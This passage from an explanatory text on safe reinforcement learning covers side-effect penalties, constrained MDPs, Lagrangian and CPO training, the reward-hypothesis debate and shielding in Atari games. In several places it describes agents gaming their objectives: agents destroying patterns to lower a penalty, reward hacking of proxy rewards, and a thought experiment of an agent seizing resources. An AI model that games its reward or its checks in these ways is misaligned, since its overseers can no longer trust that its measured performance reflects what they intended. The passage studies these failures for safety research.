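Creating patterns is hard even without a penalty. New patterns often collapse, so the agent loses the points it got for them, and a safe agent may have to leave the task half done. The penalty adds another difficulty because it also applies to yellow cells that the spawners produce, so the agent starts losing points soon after an episode begins, whatever it does. A larger λ increases these deductions along with those for real damage, so no value of λ can make this penalty a good measure of harm.

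Removing patterns is easier than creating them. Even an agent that acts at random eventually succeeds, and without a penalty the trained agents needed 131 steps on average, compared with 867 for creation. They therefore start with a high score and can lose more of it before it turns negative. But Weights & Biases found no good compromise between performance and side effects here either. Below about 0.35, the value of λ made little difference. Above that, performance fell quickly, and side effects fell only afterwards.

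In the 2019 experiments, the removal agents also learned to destroy the yellow patterns, because this brought the grid closer to its starting state. With λ at 0.5, their side effects on yellow cells rose from 0.09 to 0.91. A moderate penalty helped on levels without spawners, where the penalty tracks real damage much better. Raising λ from 0 to 1 reduced performance in removal from 0.76 to 0.70 and side effects from 0.27 to 0.19, which raised the combined score from about 26 to 36.

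On the creation task with spawners, penalising changes in what the agent could achieve worked much better than penalising every changed cell. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) gave the agent a second, arbitrary goal and penalised each action by how much it changed the agent's ability to reach that goal, compared with doing nothing. The agent was therefore penalised little for cells that change by themselves. It earned 111 percent of the reward of an agent without a penalty and caused 39 percent of the side effects, while an agent penalised for every changed cell usually earned nothing. In tests on an easier creation task, the agent stopped moving altogether when the penalty's weight was too high.

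Wainwright and Eckersley speculated that an agent must give up some performance to avoid side effects. Turner and colleagues replied that this may be true of optimal policies but need not be of the policies that training finds.

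## Limiting harm instead of pricing it: the constrained problem worked through

To set a penalty, a designer has to decide how many points a death is worth. With a constraint, the designer decides how many deaths are acceptable, and training works out the points. The usual mathematical form is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of what happens next and the reward for every step. A CMDP adds a cost, which counts unsafe events separately from the reward, and a limit d on that cost. Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recommends it as the standard framework for safe training. With one cost, the problem is

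$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here π is the policy, J_r(π) its expected return and J_C(π) its expected total cost. A task can have several costs, each with its own limit.

### The three-lives game under a limit

In the simplified version of Road Runner, an agent with three lives scores 5,600 points if it never dies on purpose, 6,400 if it does so once and 7,200 if it does so twice. Each deliberate death counts as 1 towards a limit on harm, without discounting. The agent can score 7,200 with a limit of 2, can average 6,400 with a limit of 1, and gets 5,600 with a limit of 0.

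A limit of 0.5 also makes sense, because it applies to the average over many games. The agent can toss a coin at the end of the first stretch and die only on heads, and only once. It then averages half a death and 6,000 points per game. It gets the same averages by dying twice in a quarter of its games and never in the rest. For any limit between 0 and 2,

highest average score = 5,600 + 800 × d

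This line is the frontier between deaths and score, and its slope is the number of points the agent gives up for each death it avoids. The slope depends on the agent's skill. Once the agent earns 2,000 points or more per life on level 2, the frontier is flat, and even a limit of zero deaths does not lower its score.

The coin toss is typical of constrained problems. An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that never chooses at random, but a constrained one may not, as Szepesvári (2020) explains in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. With n constraints, though, some optimal policy randomises in at most n states. The three-lives game has one constraint, and one coin toss is enough.

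Szepesvári notes that random choices can be hard to justify where people want to hold someone accountable, as with self-driving cars. But ruling them out can lower the score. Under a limit of 0.5, an agent that is not allowed to randomise can never die on purpose, so it scores 5,600 points instead of 6,000. Deciding whether any non-random policy meets a given set of constraints is also NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

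### Why the price is 800 points

The standard way to solve a constrained problem is to turn the constraint into a penalty:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

The number λ is the Lagrange multiplier, the points charged per unit of cost. Since λd is the same for every policy, the best policy for a fixed λ is simply the one with the highest score after deducting λ points per death:

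| Penalty per death | No deaths | One death | Two deaths | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 5,600 | 5,700 | 5,800 | 5,650 |
| 800 | 5,600 | 5,600 | 5,600 | 5,600 |
| 900 | 5,600 | 5,500 | 5,400 | 5,550 |

The agent does best by dying twice if the penalty per death is below 800 points, and by never dying on purpose if it is above 800. At exactly 800, the slope of the frontier, every policy in the table ties, including the one that dies twice in every game and far exceeds the limit of 0.5. With the correct multiplier, the coin toss is therefore one of the best policies, but the agent has no reason to choose it over the others.

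No other reward would make the mixture the only optimal policy either. Its expected return is the average of the expected returns of the policies in it, so it can equal the best of them but never exceed it.

This matters less if the designer wants no deliberate deaths at all, because any penalty above 800 then makes the right policy optimal. But the designer has to know that the figure is 800, and Achiam argues that a designer cannot check before training which penalty corresponds to a given safety requirement. In the three-lives game, the necessary penalty also changes as the agent improves, falling from 800 points to zero once it earns 2,000 per life on level 2, whereas the limit on deaths can stay the same.

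Achiam also argues that even if a fixed penalty eventually leads to a safe policy, it does not account for a requirement that the agent be safe during training.

### Letting training set the price

Lagrangian methods adjust the multiplier during training. After each round of games, the program measures the average cost and updates

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C - d)\bigr)$$

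where α sets the size of the adjustment. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price that rises when the cost is over the limit and can fall when the policy is safer than it needs to be.

The three-lives game shows how this can go wrong. Take a limit of 0.5 and an α of 240, and let the agent find the best policy for the current price before each update:

| Round | λ | Deliberate deaths | Score | Change in λ |
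|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 7,200 | +360 |
| 2 | 360 | 2 | 7,200 | +360 |
| 3 | 720 | 2 | 7,200 | +360 |
| 4 | 1,080 | 0 | 5,600 | −120 |
| 5 | 960 | 0 | 5,600 | −120 |
| 6 | 840 | 0 | 5,600 | −120 |
| 7 | 720 | 2 | 7,200 | +360 |

Round 7 repeats round 3, so the cycle continues forever. Over each four-round cycle, the agent averages exactly 0.5 deaths and 6,000 points, the best result the limit allows. But no single policy achieves this, because each one dies on purpose either twice in every game or never, and stopping training leaves the researcher with just one of them. One remedy is to keep the last four policies and pick one at random before each game.

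Szepesvári shows the same behaviour in a problem with one state and two actions. When the multiplier changes slowly and the policy changes quickly, the policy keeps swinging between its extremes. He recommends a fast multiplier and a slow policy instead. In his simulation the policy then settled, but it oscillated and converged slowly, which worried him in such a simple example. Almost all the papers he knew that used two speeds had a slow multiplier and a fast policy, and he had not seen a complete proof that his version works.

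Neural networks usually change their policy gradually, but the oscillation is still a problem in practice. In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel addressed it with a PID controller, a tool from control engineering used in many industrial machines. The basic update responds only to the excess cost accumulated so far, while theirs also responds to the current excess and to how fast the cost is rising, so the penalty weight can increase before the agent is far over the limit. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) extends this approach with a controller that also estimates and compensates for disturbances, and shows that the basic and PID versions are special cases of it.

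*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related weakness. For a fixed policy, the penalty term is linear in λ, so the multiplier that enforces the limit most strongly is the largest allowed when the policy is over the limit and zero when it is under. The paper calls this jump "bang-bang" behaviour and proposes an update that avoids it.

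Lagrangian training can also fail to meet the limit at all. In *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026), a Lagrangian agent in a simulated racing task exceeded its limit at each of the three settings tried.

### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, designed CPO to keep an agent close to its limit throughout training. A Lagrangian method promises to meet the limit only once training has converged. CPO instead builds the limit into every update, which looks for the new policy with the highest estimated return that satisfies two conditions:

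- its estimated cost is at most d
- it differs from the old policy by at most a set amount, δ

The second condition is necessary because the program estimates return and cost from games played with the old policy, and these estimates are reliable only for similar policies. To make the calculation manageable for a neural network, CPO treats return and cost as linear functions of the network's weights near their current values. It calculates the multiplier from scratch at each update, so an old multiplier cannot cause the cycle in the table above.

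In the three-lives game, consider policies that die at most once, with probability p, after the first stretch. Their expected number of deaths is p, and their expected score is 5,600 + 800p. Suppose the limit is 0.5 expected deaths and each update can change p by at most 0.1. An agent that starts at p = 0.3 moves to 0.4 and then to 0.5, where it stops with 6,000 points. No fixed penalty makes this mixture the unique best policy. If the agent starts at 0.8, no policy within reach meets the limit, so CPO ignores the score and lowers p to 0.7, then 0.6, then 0.5.

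Real estimates contain errors, so an update can overshoot. Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far:

$$J_C(\text{new policy}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\, m}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here m is the largest amount, over all states, by which a single choice by the new policy is expected to change the cost. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400m. Even if m is only 0.01, the bound allows the cost to exceed the limit by 14, so it is of little use when the limit is 0.5.

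CPO did much better than this in tests with simulated robots. It brought the cost almost directly to the limit, while a Lagrangian method often went over the limit or stayed too far below it. In most of the tests, the researchers also added a safety margin by counting the estimated chance of soon entering an unsafe state as part of the cost. Achiam later found that CPO fell short on a harder set of tasks, Safety Gym, and turned to the PID version of Lagrangian training.

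### Whether one reward can express safety

A CMDP keeps points and harm separate, and researchers disagree about whether this is ever necessary. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, argues that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward, and warns against confusing this claim with the reward hypothesis. It also says that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and an aversion to risk. It considers methods for several objectives to be specialised, and says that solutions to specialised problems do not usually generalise.

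In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply to Silver and colleagues that multiple rewards are the general case and a single reward is the special case. A single reward is a list with one entry, so a method for several rewards also works for one. They add that an agent that keeps its objectives separate can adapt quickly when people change their priorities and, when something goes wrong, can report which trade-off it made.

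Their mathematical objection is that a weighted sum cannot reach every reasonable compromise. Suppose the three-lives game gives 5,600 points with no deliberate deaths, 6,000 with one (instead of 6,400) and 7,200 with two. A designer who allows at most one deliberate death in any game wants the policy that scores 6,000. With a fixed penalty per death, that policy beats the one with no deaths only if the penalty is below 400 points, and beats the one with two deaths only if it is above 1,200, so no penalty makes it the best of the three.

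But a single reward can lead the agent to the right policy if the penalty varies between deaths. If the first death carries no penalty and the second loses the agent 2,000 points, the three policies earn 5,600, 6,000 and 5,200, and the agent correctly chooses the second. The example therefore counts against penalising every death equally, but not against using a single reward. It does not refute Silver and colleagues' general position, although their remark about weighted combinations does not help here.

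Vamplew and colleagues' other example is a strict order of priorities, such as avoiding deaths first and collecting points second. In general, no single number can represent such an order. Suppose an agent can accept any risk p of dying and earns 1,000√p points for it. If the penalty for dying is 5,000 points, its best choice is a risk of 1 percent. If the penalty is 50,000 points, its best choice is 0.01 percent. A larger penalty reduces the risk further but never to zero, whereas an agent with strict priorities would take no risk. In the three-lives game, which has only a few distinct choices, any penalty above 800 has the same effect as strict priorities.

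Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is too limiting for problems with constraints on expected values, because combining the rewards is not enough to solve them. He still advises researchers to concentrate on single-reward methods, since Lagrangian training uses them to improve the policy while it adjusts the weight on the constraint. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, sets out to specify exactly which requirements a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold, rather than simply confirm or reject it.

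The dispute matters little for the games discussed so far. If a designer wants an agent never to die on purpose, a single reward can express that. The constraint is useful because the designer doesn't need to work out how large the penalty for dying should be.

Vamplew and colleagues also object on safety grounds to maximising one reward. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets a reward for every round pebble it collects and becomes so capable that it builds new technologies or a company to get more. Vamplew and colleagues find this uncomfortably close to the well-known thought experiment about a superintelligent machine that uses all available resources to make paperclips. An explicit second objective for safety would help only if the designers had thought of the harm.

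### When one reward can stand in for another

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when it is safe to train on a substitute, or proxy, for the reward that the designer really cares about. They call two rewards hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

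If no such pair of policies exists, an agent that improves on the proxy can never get worse by the true reward.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks cleaning one room above cleaning two. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic alone to cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would rather have those two cleaned.

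This example allows only eight policies, one for each combination of rooms. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, every reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. If random policies are also allowed, no such proxy exists, because two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

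Expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. If two rewards weight these frequencies in different proportions, some small change in behaviour raises one return and lowers the other. An agent that takes every action with some probability can always make that change. Restricting the agent to policies that score nearly the maximum on the proxy reward doesn't help, because small changes are still possible among those policies.

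In the three-lives game, a slightly wrong penalty can rank a worse agent above a better one. Suppose a deliberate death is really as bad as losing 1,000 points, but the designer deducts 900. Both penalties rank the three original policies the same way, with no deaths first and two deaths last. But a fourth, clumsier agent that never dies on purpose and scores 5,450 should rank above the agent that dies once, which gets 6,400 − 1,000 = 5,400 under the true penalty. The designer's penalty gives the agent that dies once 5,500, so it ranks higher instead.

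The disagreement in this case is small, but the definition treats all disagreements equally, regardless of their size or whether training is likely to find the policies involved. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict and that a hackable reward will not necessarily lead to hacking. Their theorem rules out a guarantee for all policies, but it cannot be used to predict how often agents will exploit a proxy.

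They list constrained reinforcement learning among the possible alternatives to maximising a reward. But a designer can get the cost wrong too. If the cost in the three-lives game counted every lost life, all three policies would have a cost of 3, because the agent loses its remaining lives on level 2 anyway. A limit of 3 would allow all three policies, and a limit of 2 would rule them all out.

One criticism of constraints is that they only move the problem of specifying what people want from one place to another. Achiam answers that designers can learn costs from human judgements, just as they learn rewards. He conjectures that costs may also transfer better between tasks than rewards do. A rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building, whereas a reward for assembling one product gives little information about how to assemble another.

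### Disastrous games within the limit

Even with a well-chosen cost, a limit on the average alone allows rare games with many harmful events. An agent that causes 100 harmful events in one game out of 200, and none in the others, averages 0.5 per game. An agent that causes one event in every second game has the same average, so both meet the same limit. For this reason, Goodall and Belardinelli think CMDPs are often inappropriate where safety is critical.

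*SHAPO* (2026) reports that, in two simulated walking robots, standard methods reduced the average cost per episode but left some episodes with very high costs. The paper's method reduced these high costs more consistently.

Discounting can weaken the limit further. If γ is 0.99 and the program discounts costs in the same way as rewards, a death more than 70 steps into the game has a discounted cost below 0.5. At four frames per step, 70 steps take less than five seconds of play. An agent that waited that long could die on purpose once in every game and still meet a limit of 0.5.

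Goodall and Belardinelli limit the probability of any violation instead:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_\pi(\text{no violation}) \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

With ε = 0.01, at most one game in 100 may contain a violation. This excludes the agent that meets an average limit by causing a little harm in half its games, but it has a gap of its own. In a game where the agent has already broken the rule, further violations do not count, so it may as well commit as many as are profitable:

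| Policy in the three-lives game | Average score | Average deliberate deaths | Games with any deliberate death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never dies on purpose | 5,600 | 0 | 0% |
| Dies once in half its games | 6,000 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Dies twice in a quarter of its games | 6,000 | 0.5 | 25% |
| Dies twice in half its games | 6,400 | 1 | 50% |

If the designer allows deliberate deaths in half of all games, the best policy is the one in the last row, which averages twice as many deaths as a limit of 0.5 deaths per game would permit. Limiting the probability of a violation is therefore appropriate when the first violation is the disaster, as when a robot breaks. If each violation adds more harm, the designer also needs to limit the total.

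When the cost is an undiscounted count of violations, the share of games with at least one violation cannot exceed the average number of violations per game. An average limit of 0.01 therefore also keeps violations to at most 1 percent of games. Limiting the average to zero is equivalent to limiting the probability of a violation to zero. A designer can also write the probability limit as a CMDP constraint by assigning a cost of 1 to the first violation in a game and 0 to later ones.

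Achiam mentions two other ways to tighten the limit on average cost. One is to limit the average cost of the worst games, such as the worst tenth. In the table, that figure is 1 for the agent that dies once in half its games and 2 for the agent that dies twice in a quarter of them, so a limit of 1 would allow the first agent and exclude the second, even though their averages over all games are the same. The other is to set a separate limit for every state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with a neural network that supplies a multiplier for each state, but according to the paper, such a network can make the oscillations of Lagrangian training worse.

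A low probability of violation is hard to achieve and to verify. If an agent makes 4,500 decisions in a five-minute game and may break a rule in only 1 percent of its games, it can commit about one violation in 450,000 decisions. To be 95 percent confident that it meets this standard, a researcher would have to watch it play about 300 games in a row without a violation.

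## Blocking unsafe moves: shields in Seaquest, Double Dunk and other Atari games

A penalty or a cost limit protects an agent only if the agent has learned which moves to avoid, and the Pong agent kept forgetting its forbidden zone. A shield checks each move the agent proposes and replaces any that would break a safety property, so the agent need not have learned the rule. The Blocker that Saunders and colleagues trained for Road Runner was a simple shield that imitated a person's decisions. Most other shields predict what a move will lead to, using a model that the designer wrote, an exact copy of the game, or a model learned from play.

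### A shield computed in advance

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields to reinforcement learning. The designer supplies a safety rule, written in a formal language for statements about time, and an abstraction, a simplified description of how the environment can behave. The abstraction can leave out most details but must allow for everything that could happen to the quantities in the rule.

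Their running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Up to 1 litre flows out every second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. After opening or closing the valve, the controller has to leave it in that position for at least three seconds, to limit wear. The tank must never overflow or run dry. The agent tries to learn to save energy, and the shield enforces these rules.

To compute the shield, a program treats the problem as a game between the controller and an opponent who sets the flow of water each second, within the known limits. The game has only 602 states, and the program finds every one from which the controller can keep to the rule forever, whatever the opponent does. The shield allows only moves that are certain to lead to one of these states. Opening the valve commits the controller to three seconds of inflow, which can add 6 litres. From 93 litres the tank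 could reach 99, which is allowed, but from 94 it could reach 100, which is not. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve above 93 litres. Closing the valve can lose 3 litres in the same way, so the shield blocks closing it until the tank holds 4 litres.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield never lets the agent break the rule and interferes as little as possible, blocking a move only if the abstraction allows that move to lead to an unavoidable violation. Both results depend on the abstraction being right. For example, if 3 litres a second could flow in, the tank could overflow even with the shield on.

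A shield can give the agent a list of safe moves to choose from, or it can let the agent choose and then replace the choice if it is unsafe. The second method also works for an agent that has finished training. If the agent is still learning, the designer has to decide what reward to record for the rejected move. A negative reward teaches the agent to stop proposing the move. If the rejected move instead gets the reward that its replacement earned, the agent may keep proposing it forever. With either reward, the shield has to stay on after training, because nothing guarantees that the agent's own policy is safe.

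### Trying out the moves in the emulator

No such abstraction existed for Atari games, and Giacobbe and Kroening considered one too hard to construct automatically. Their 2021 bounded-prescience shield instead uses the game's emulator, which can run ahead from the current state and then return to it. This allows the shield to check what a move leads to before the agent makes it.

The shield first simulates the next H steps the agent would take. If none reaches an unsafe state, the agent plays its move. Otherwise, the shield tries other sequences of moves and plays the agent's highest-ranked move among those that begin at least one safe sequence of H steps. If every sequence leads to an unsafe state, the shield plays the agent's original choice. In Freeway, the shield blocks "up" when a car is about to pass in front of the bird and allows it when the lane is clear.

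A shield that looks H steps ahead, with n possible moves at each step, may have to check up to n^H sequences. An Atari joystick allows 18 moves, which gives up to 5,832 sequences for three steps and 1,889,568 for five. The shield usually checks far fewer, since unsafe states are rare and the agent's own plan is often safe. It also stores the unsafe sequences it has found from one step to the next.

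Looking three steps ahead was enough for the shield to prevent all violations of the rules that Giacobbe and Kroening considered simple, such as those against overheating the gun in Assault or stepping out of bounds in Double Dunk. The shield also prevented violations of some harder rules that an agent had already kept in most of its runs. It didn't help with any of the 26 rules that DQN broke in every run.

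In Bowling, for example, a throw that misses all the pins breaks a rule, but only hundreds of frames after the ball is thrown. By the time the shield can detect the miss by looking five steps ahead, every sequence of moves leads to it, so the shield lets the agent carry on. To prevent the miss, the shield would have to look ahead from the moment of the throw. Looking even 50 steps ahead would mean checking up to 18^50 sequences, or about 6 × 10^62.

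An agent that looks only a few steps ahead can also walk into a trap. Goodall and Belardinelli illustrate this with a robot that can see two squares ahead. It avoids a vat of acid directly in its path, but steps onto a conveyor belt that carries it into another vat. They also found the bounded-prescience shield too slow to use during training, when an agent makes most of its mistakes.

### A shield with a learned model

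Approximate model-based shielding, which Goodall and Belardinelli presented in 2023, requires neither a hand-written model nor a copy of the game. It needs only labels for unsafe states, which they took from the 2021 study. It builds on DreamerV3 and its learned model of the game, and has four parts:

- The world model predicts what happens after each move, including a cost of 10 for every state that breaks the rule.
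- The task policy practises inside the model to score points.
- The backup policy practises inside the model to keep the predicted cost low and ignores points.
- Two safety critics estimate the cost that the task policy will run up after the simulation stops.

Before each move, the shield simulates 512 possible futures. Each one starts with the proposed move and continues with the task policy for H = 15 steps, which is one second of play. The shield then adds up the cost of each future:

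$$\text{cost} = \sum_{t=1}^{H-1} \gamma^{\,t-1} c_t + \min(v_1, v_2)$$

Here c_t is the predicted cost at step t, and v_1 and v_2 are the two critics' estimates at the last simulated step. The shield uses the lower estimate to avoid being overcautious. A future counts as safe if its cost is below 10 × γ^29, which is about 9.17 with a discount factor of 0.997. A violation at step 10 adds about 9.73, so a future containing one counts as unsafe. The cut-off corresponds to a violation at step 30, two seconds ahead, and the critics are meant to cover the second half of that time.

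If at least 99 percent of the futures are safe (at least 507 of the 512), the agent plays its move. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the move instead.

The learned shield checks what the agent would probably do next, whereas the bounded-prescience shield allows a move if any safe continuation exists. Suppose the gun in Assault is getting hot and the task policy would keep firing until the gun overheats a second later. The bounded-prescience shield lets the agent fire for now because it could still stop in time, but the learned shield hands control to the backup policy straight away.

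The critics are less strict than the simulation because they estimate an average. If a future ends in a position with a 50% chance of a violation, they add only about 5, and the future still counts as safe. Beyond the first second, the shield therefore reacts mainly to violations that are almost certain.

Goodall and Belardinelli prove only a weak guarantee for their test. They allow for an error of 9 percentage points in the estimate, so a move that passes at 99 percent has at least a 90 percent chance of being followed by 30 safe steps. A five-minute game contains 150 such stretches. If an agent had exactly a 90 percent chance of staying safe in each stretch, independently of the others, it would finish about one game in seven million without a violation. The guarantee also assumes that the world model is nearly perfect. With these settings, its probabilities for the next state could be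 off by at most 0.003 in any state. Goodall and Belardinelli call this assumption quite strong, though they think it may matter only for states relevant to safety. Early in training, before the agent has learned every part of the shield, there is hardly any guarantee.

### Results in five games

The tests of the shield covered five games, with 10 million training steps in each. In Assault, the agent must not get hit or overheat its gun. In Double Dunk, it must not step out of bounds or shoot before clearing the ball. In Enduro, it must not crash, and in Kung-Fu Master, it must not lose energy or a life. In Seaquest, the agent's submarine may surface only with a rescued diver on board, and it must not run out of oxygen or get hit.

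The table compares the shielded agent with plain DreamerV3, with DreamerV3 under a Lagrangian penalty, whose size training adjusts, and with two older agents that trained only on points:

| Game | Measure | DreamerV3 | Lagrangian penalty | Shield | IQN | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | Best score | 14,738 | 19,832 | 44,467 | 9,959 | 9,632 |
| | Violations | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 24,462 | 24,019 |
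| Double Dunk | Best score | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | did not learn |
| | Violations | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 188,363 | did not learn |
| Enduro | Best score | 2,369 | 2,365 | 2,367 | 2,375 | 2,383 |
| | Violations | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 129,012 | 108,000 |
| Kung-Fu Master | Best score | 97,000 | 97,200 | 117,200 | 51,600 | 59,500 |
| | Violations | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 284,909 | 612,762 |
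| Seaquest | Best score | 4,860 | 1,940 | 145,550 | 34,150 | 1,900 |
| | Violations | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 53,516 | 67,101 |

In Double Dunk, all three versions of DreamerV3 reached a best score of 24. The plain agent broke a rule once every 11 steps, the penalised agent once every 28 and the shielded agent once every 151, so the shield prevented 92 percent of the plain agent's violations. But every agent that learned the game had a best score of exactly 24, which suggests that this is the highest score possible. If so, the best score could not show whether the shield improved play, and it would show worse play only if the shielded agent never reached 24.

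The largest reduction came in Kung-Fu Master, where the shielded agent had 97 percent fewer violations than the plain one and its best score was 21 percent higher. The agent with the penalty broke the rule a third more often than the plain agent. In Assault, the shield prevented a third of the violations, and the best score tripled.

The shield helped least in Enduro. It reduced crashes by 21 percent, with a score difference of two points, but unshielded Rainbow and IQN agents crashed less often than the shielded agent and scored slightly more. Goodall and Belardinelli could not explain this but suggested that DreamerV3 may not suit the game.

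The experiment's design limits what these figures can show. Each agent trained only once per game, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The score comes from the best episode, which gives little idea of how the agent usually played. The violations are totals for all of training, including the period when the world model could not yet predict anything useful, so they do not measure how often a finished agent breaks the rule. Each step is also labelled separately, so a player who stays out of bounds for 20 steps may count as 20 violations.

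The Lagrangian agent was probably not a strong competitor. Goodall and Belardinelli took its settings from earlier work on simulated robots. The Lagrange multiplier started at one millionth, so the penalty may have been too small to matter for much of training. They acknowledge that the Lagrangian method could depend more on careful tuning than theirs does.

### RECREG: testing whether the backup policy could cope

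In 2026, Goodall and Belardinelli presented another shield, RECREG, and tested it on Seaquest with five training runs per method. It also has a task policy and a backup policy, but its simulations use the backup policy instead of the task policy after the proposed move. The shield therefore blocks a move only if the backup policy probably could not prevent a violation afterwards. In the Assault example, it would let the agent keep firing as long as the backup policy could still stop in time.

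RECREG also has another way of training the agent on rejected moves. Its version for small problems, which stores values in a table, sets the value of a rejected move to zero. This works only if rewards are never negative. In a game that deducts points, zero could be the highest value, and the agent would then prefer the moves that the shield rejects, much as an agent with only negative rewards prefers to die.

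For small problems, Goodall and Belardinelli prove that RECREG can keep the risk of any violation in an episode below a chosen limit. The designer divides the permitted risk among the steps, and the shield rejects any move whose risk exceeds that step's share. With a 1 percent limit and 27,000 steps, the maximum episode length in the Seaquest tests, each step's share is about 0.00004 percent. A shield that simulates 512 futures cannot measure a risk that small, because a single unsafe future counts as 0.2 percent. In the tests, the shield instead allowed a risk of 1 percent at every step. Over a full episode, these shares add up to far more than 100 percent, so the theorem guarantees nothing for Seaquest.

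### Two rules for one submarine

The first rule in the new tests was much the same as in 2023, except that the part about surfacing applied only once the submarine had dived. The second rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps (about two seconds) of picking up a diver.

A single screenshot doesn't show whether the agent is keeping the second rule, because the submarine may have picked up the diver on board one step ago or 40. The researchers therefore added a small automaton, a device with a fixed number of states, that counts the steps since the pick-up and registers a violation when the count reaches its limit. The shield has to look further ahead than that limit, so they extended its simulations from 30 steps to 50 for this rule.

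The comparison covers six methods. Four are versions of DreamerV3, one plain and one each with a Lagrangian penalty, the 2023 shield and RECREG. The other two, PPO with a Lagrangian penalty and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), learn without a world model. The table gives the average return and the violation rate, which is presumably the number of violations per 10,000 steps. The figures after ± are standard errors.

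| Method | Rule 1: return | Rule 1: violation rate | Rule 2: return | Rule 2: violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 2,440 ± 400 | 5.30 ± 0.66 | 2,440 ± 400 | 17.9 ± 5.8 |
| DreamerV3, Lagrangian penalty | 706 ± 162 | 9.83 ± 1.39 | 580 ± 54 | 1.86 ± 0.89 |
| DreamerV3, 2023 shield | 2,350 ± 340 | 4.20 ± 0.22 | 2,480 ± 483 | 2.00 ± 0.77 |
| DreamerV3, RECREG | 3,140 ± 326 | 4.43 ± 0.19 | 2,700 ± 364 | 2.52 ± 0.67 |
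| PPO, Lagrangian penalty | 506 ± 8 | 25.6 ± 0.5 | 80 ± 11 | 16.8 ± 2.2 |
| CPO | 543 ± 47 | 23.9 ± 2.0 | 342 ± 17 | 22.0 ± 4.5 |

Under the first rule, the shields made little difference. The violation rate was 21 percent lower with the 2023 shield than without one, and 16 percent lower with RECREG. RECREG had the highest return, 700 points above plain DreamerV3. But with five runs each, the standard error of that difference is about 516 points, so chance could easily explain it. Chance could also easily explain the lower violation rates.

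The result is clearer for the second rule. The 2023 shield reduced the violation rate by 89 percent and RECREG reduced it by 86 percent, and neither lowered the average return. The returns are uncertain enough that a loss of several hundred points could have gone unnoticed.

The Lagrangian agent had the lowest violation rate of the six agents under the second rule. It cut the rate from 17.9 to 1.86, slightly more than either shield did. But its return fell from 2,440 to 580, a 76 percent loss that is much too large to be chance. The easiest way to obey this rule is never to pick up a diver, because the count then never starts. An agent that never picked one up could not surface without losing a life and would soon run out of oxygen, which would also explain the low return. Goodall and Belardinelli do not report how many divers the agent rescued, so this explanation is a guess.

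Under the first rule, the Lagrangian agent earned 71 percent less return than the plain agent and had almost twice its violation rate. The multiplier started at 0.01 this time instead of one millionth, so a penalty that was too weak is a less likely explanation for the poor result. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the method's difficulties in the paper's other benchmark to a fluctuating penalty.

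The low scores of PPO and CPO are weak evidence about constraints in general. Both agents learn without a world model and usually need much more experience than DreamerV3, so they may not have learned to play. Results without a constraint would have settled the question, but the paper gives none for either agent.

### Why the record of 145,550 points is not comparable

In 2023, a shielded agent scored 145,550 points in Seaquest, 30 times the best score of plain DreamerV3. In 2026, the same kind of shield averaged 2,350 points under almost the same rule, slightly less than the plain agent. The two results need not contradict each other, because the first is the best episode score from one training run and the second is an average over five runs.

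An agent's best score can be far higher than its average. Suppose an agent scores 900 points in each of 99 episodes and 145,550 in one. Its average is about 2,350, so its best score is about 62 times its average, although it plays poorly in almost every episode. The two studies also used neural networks of different sizes and some different shield settings, so even two averages would not be strictly comparable.

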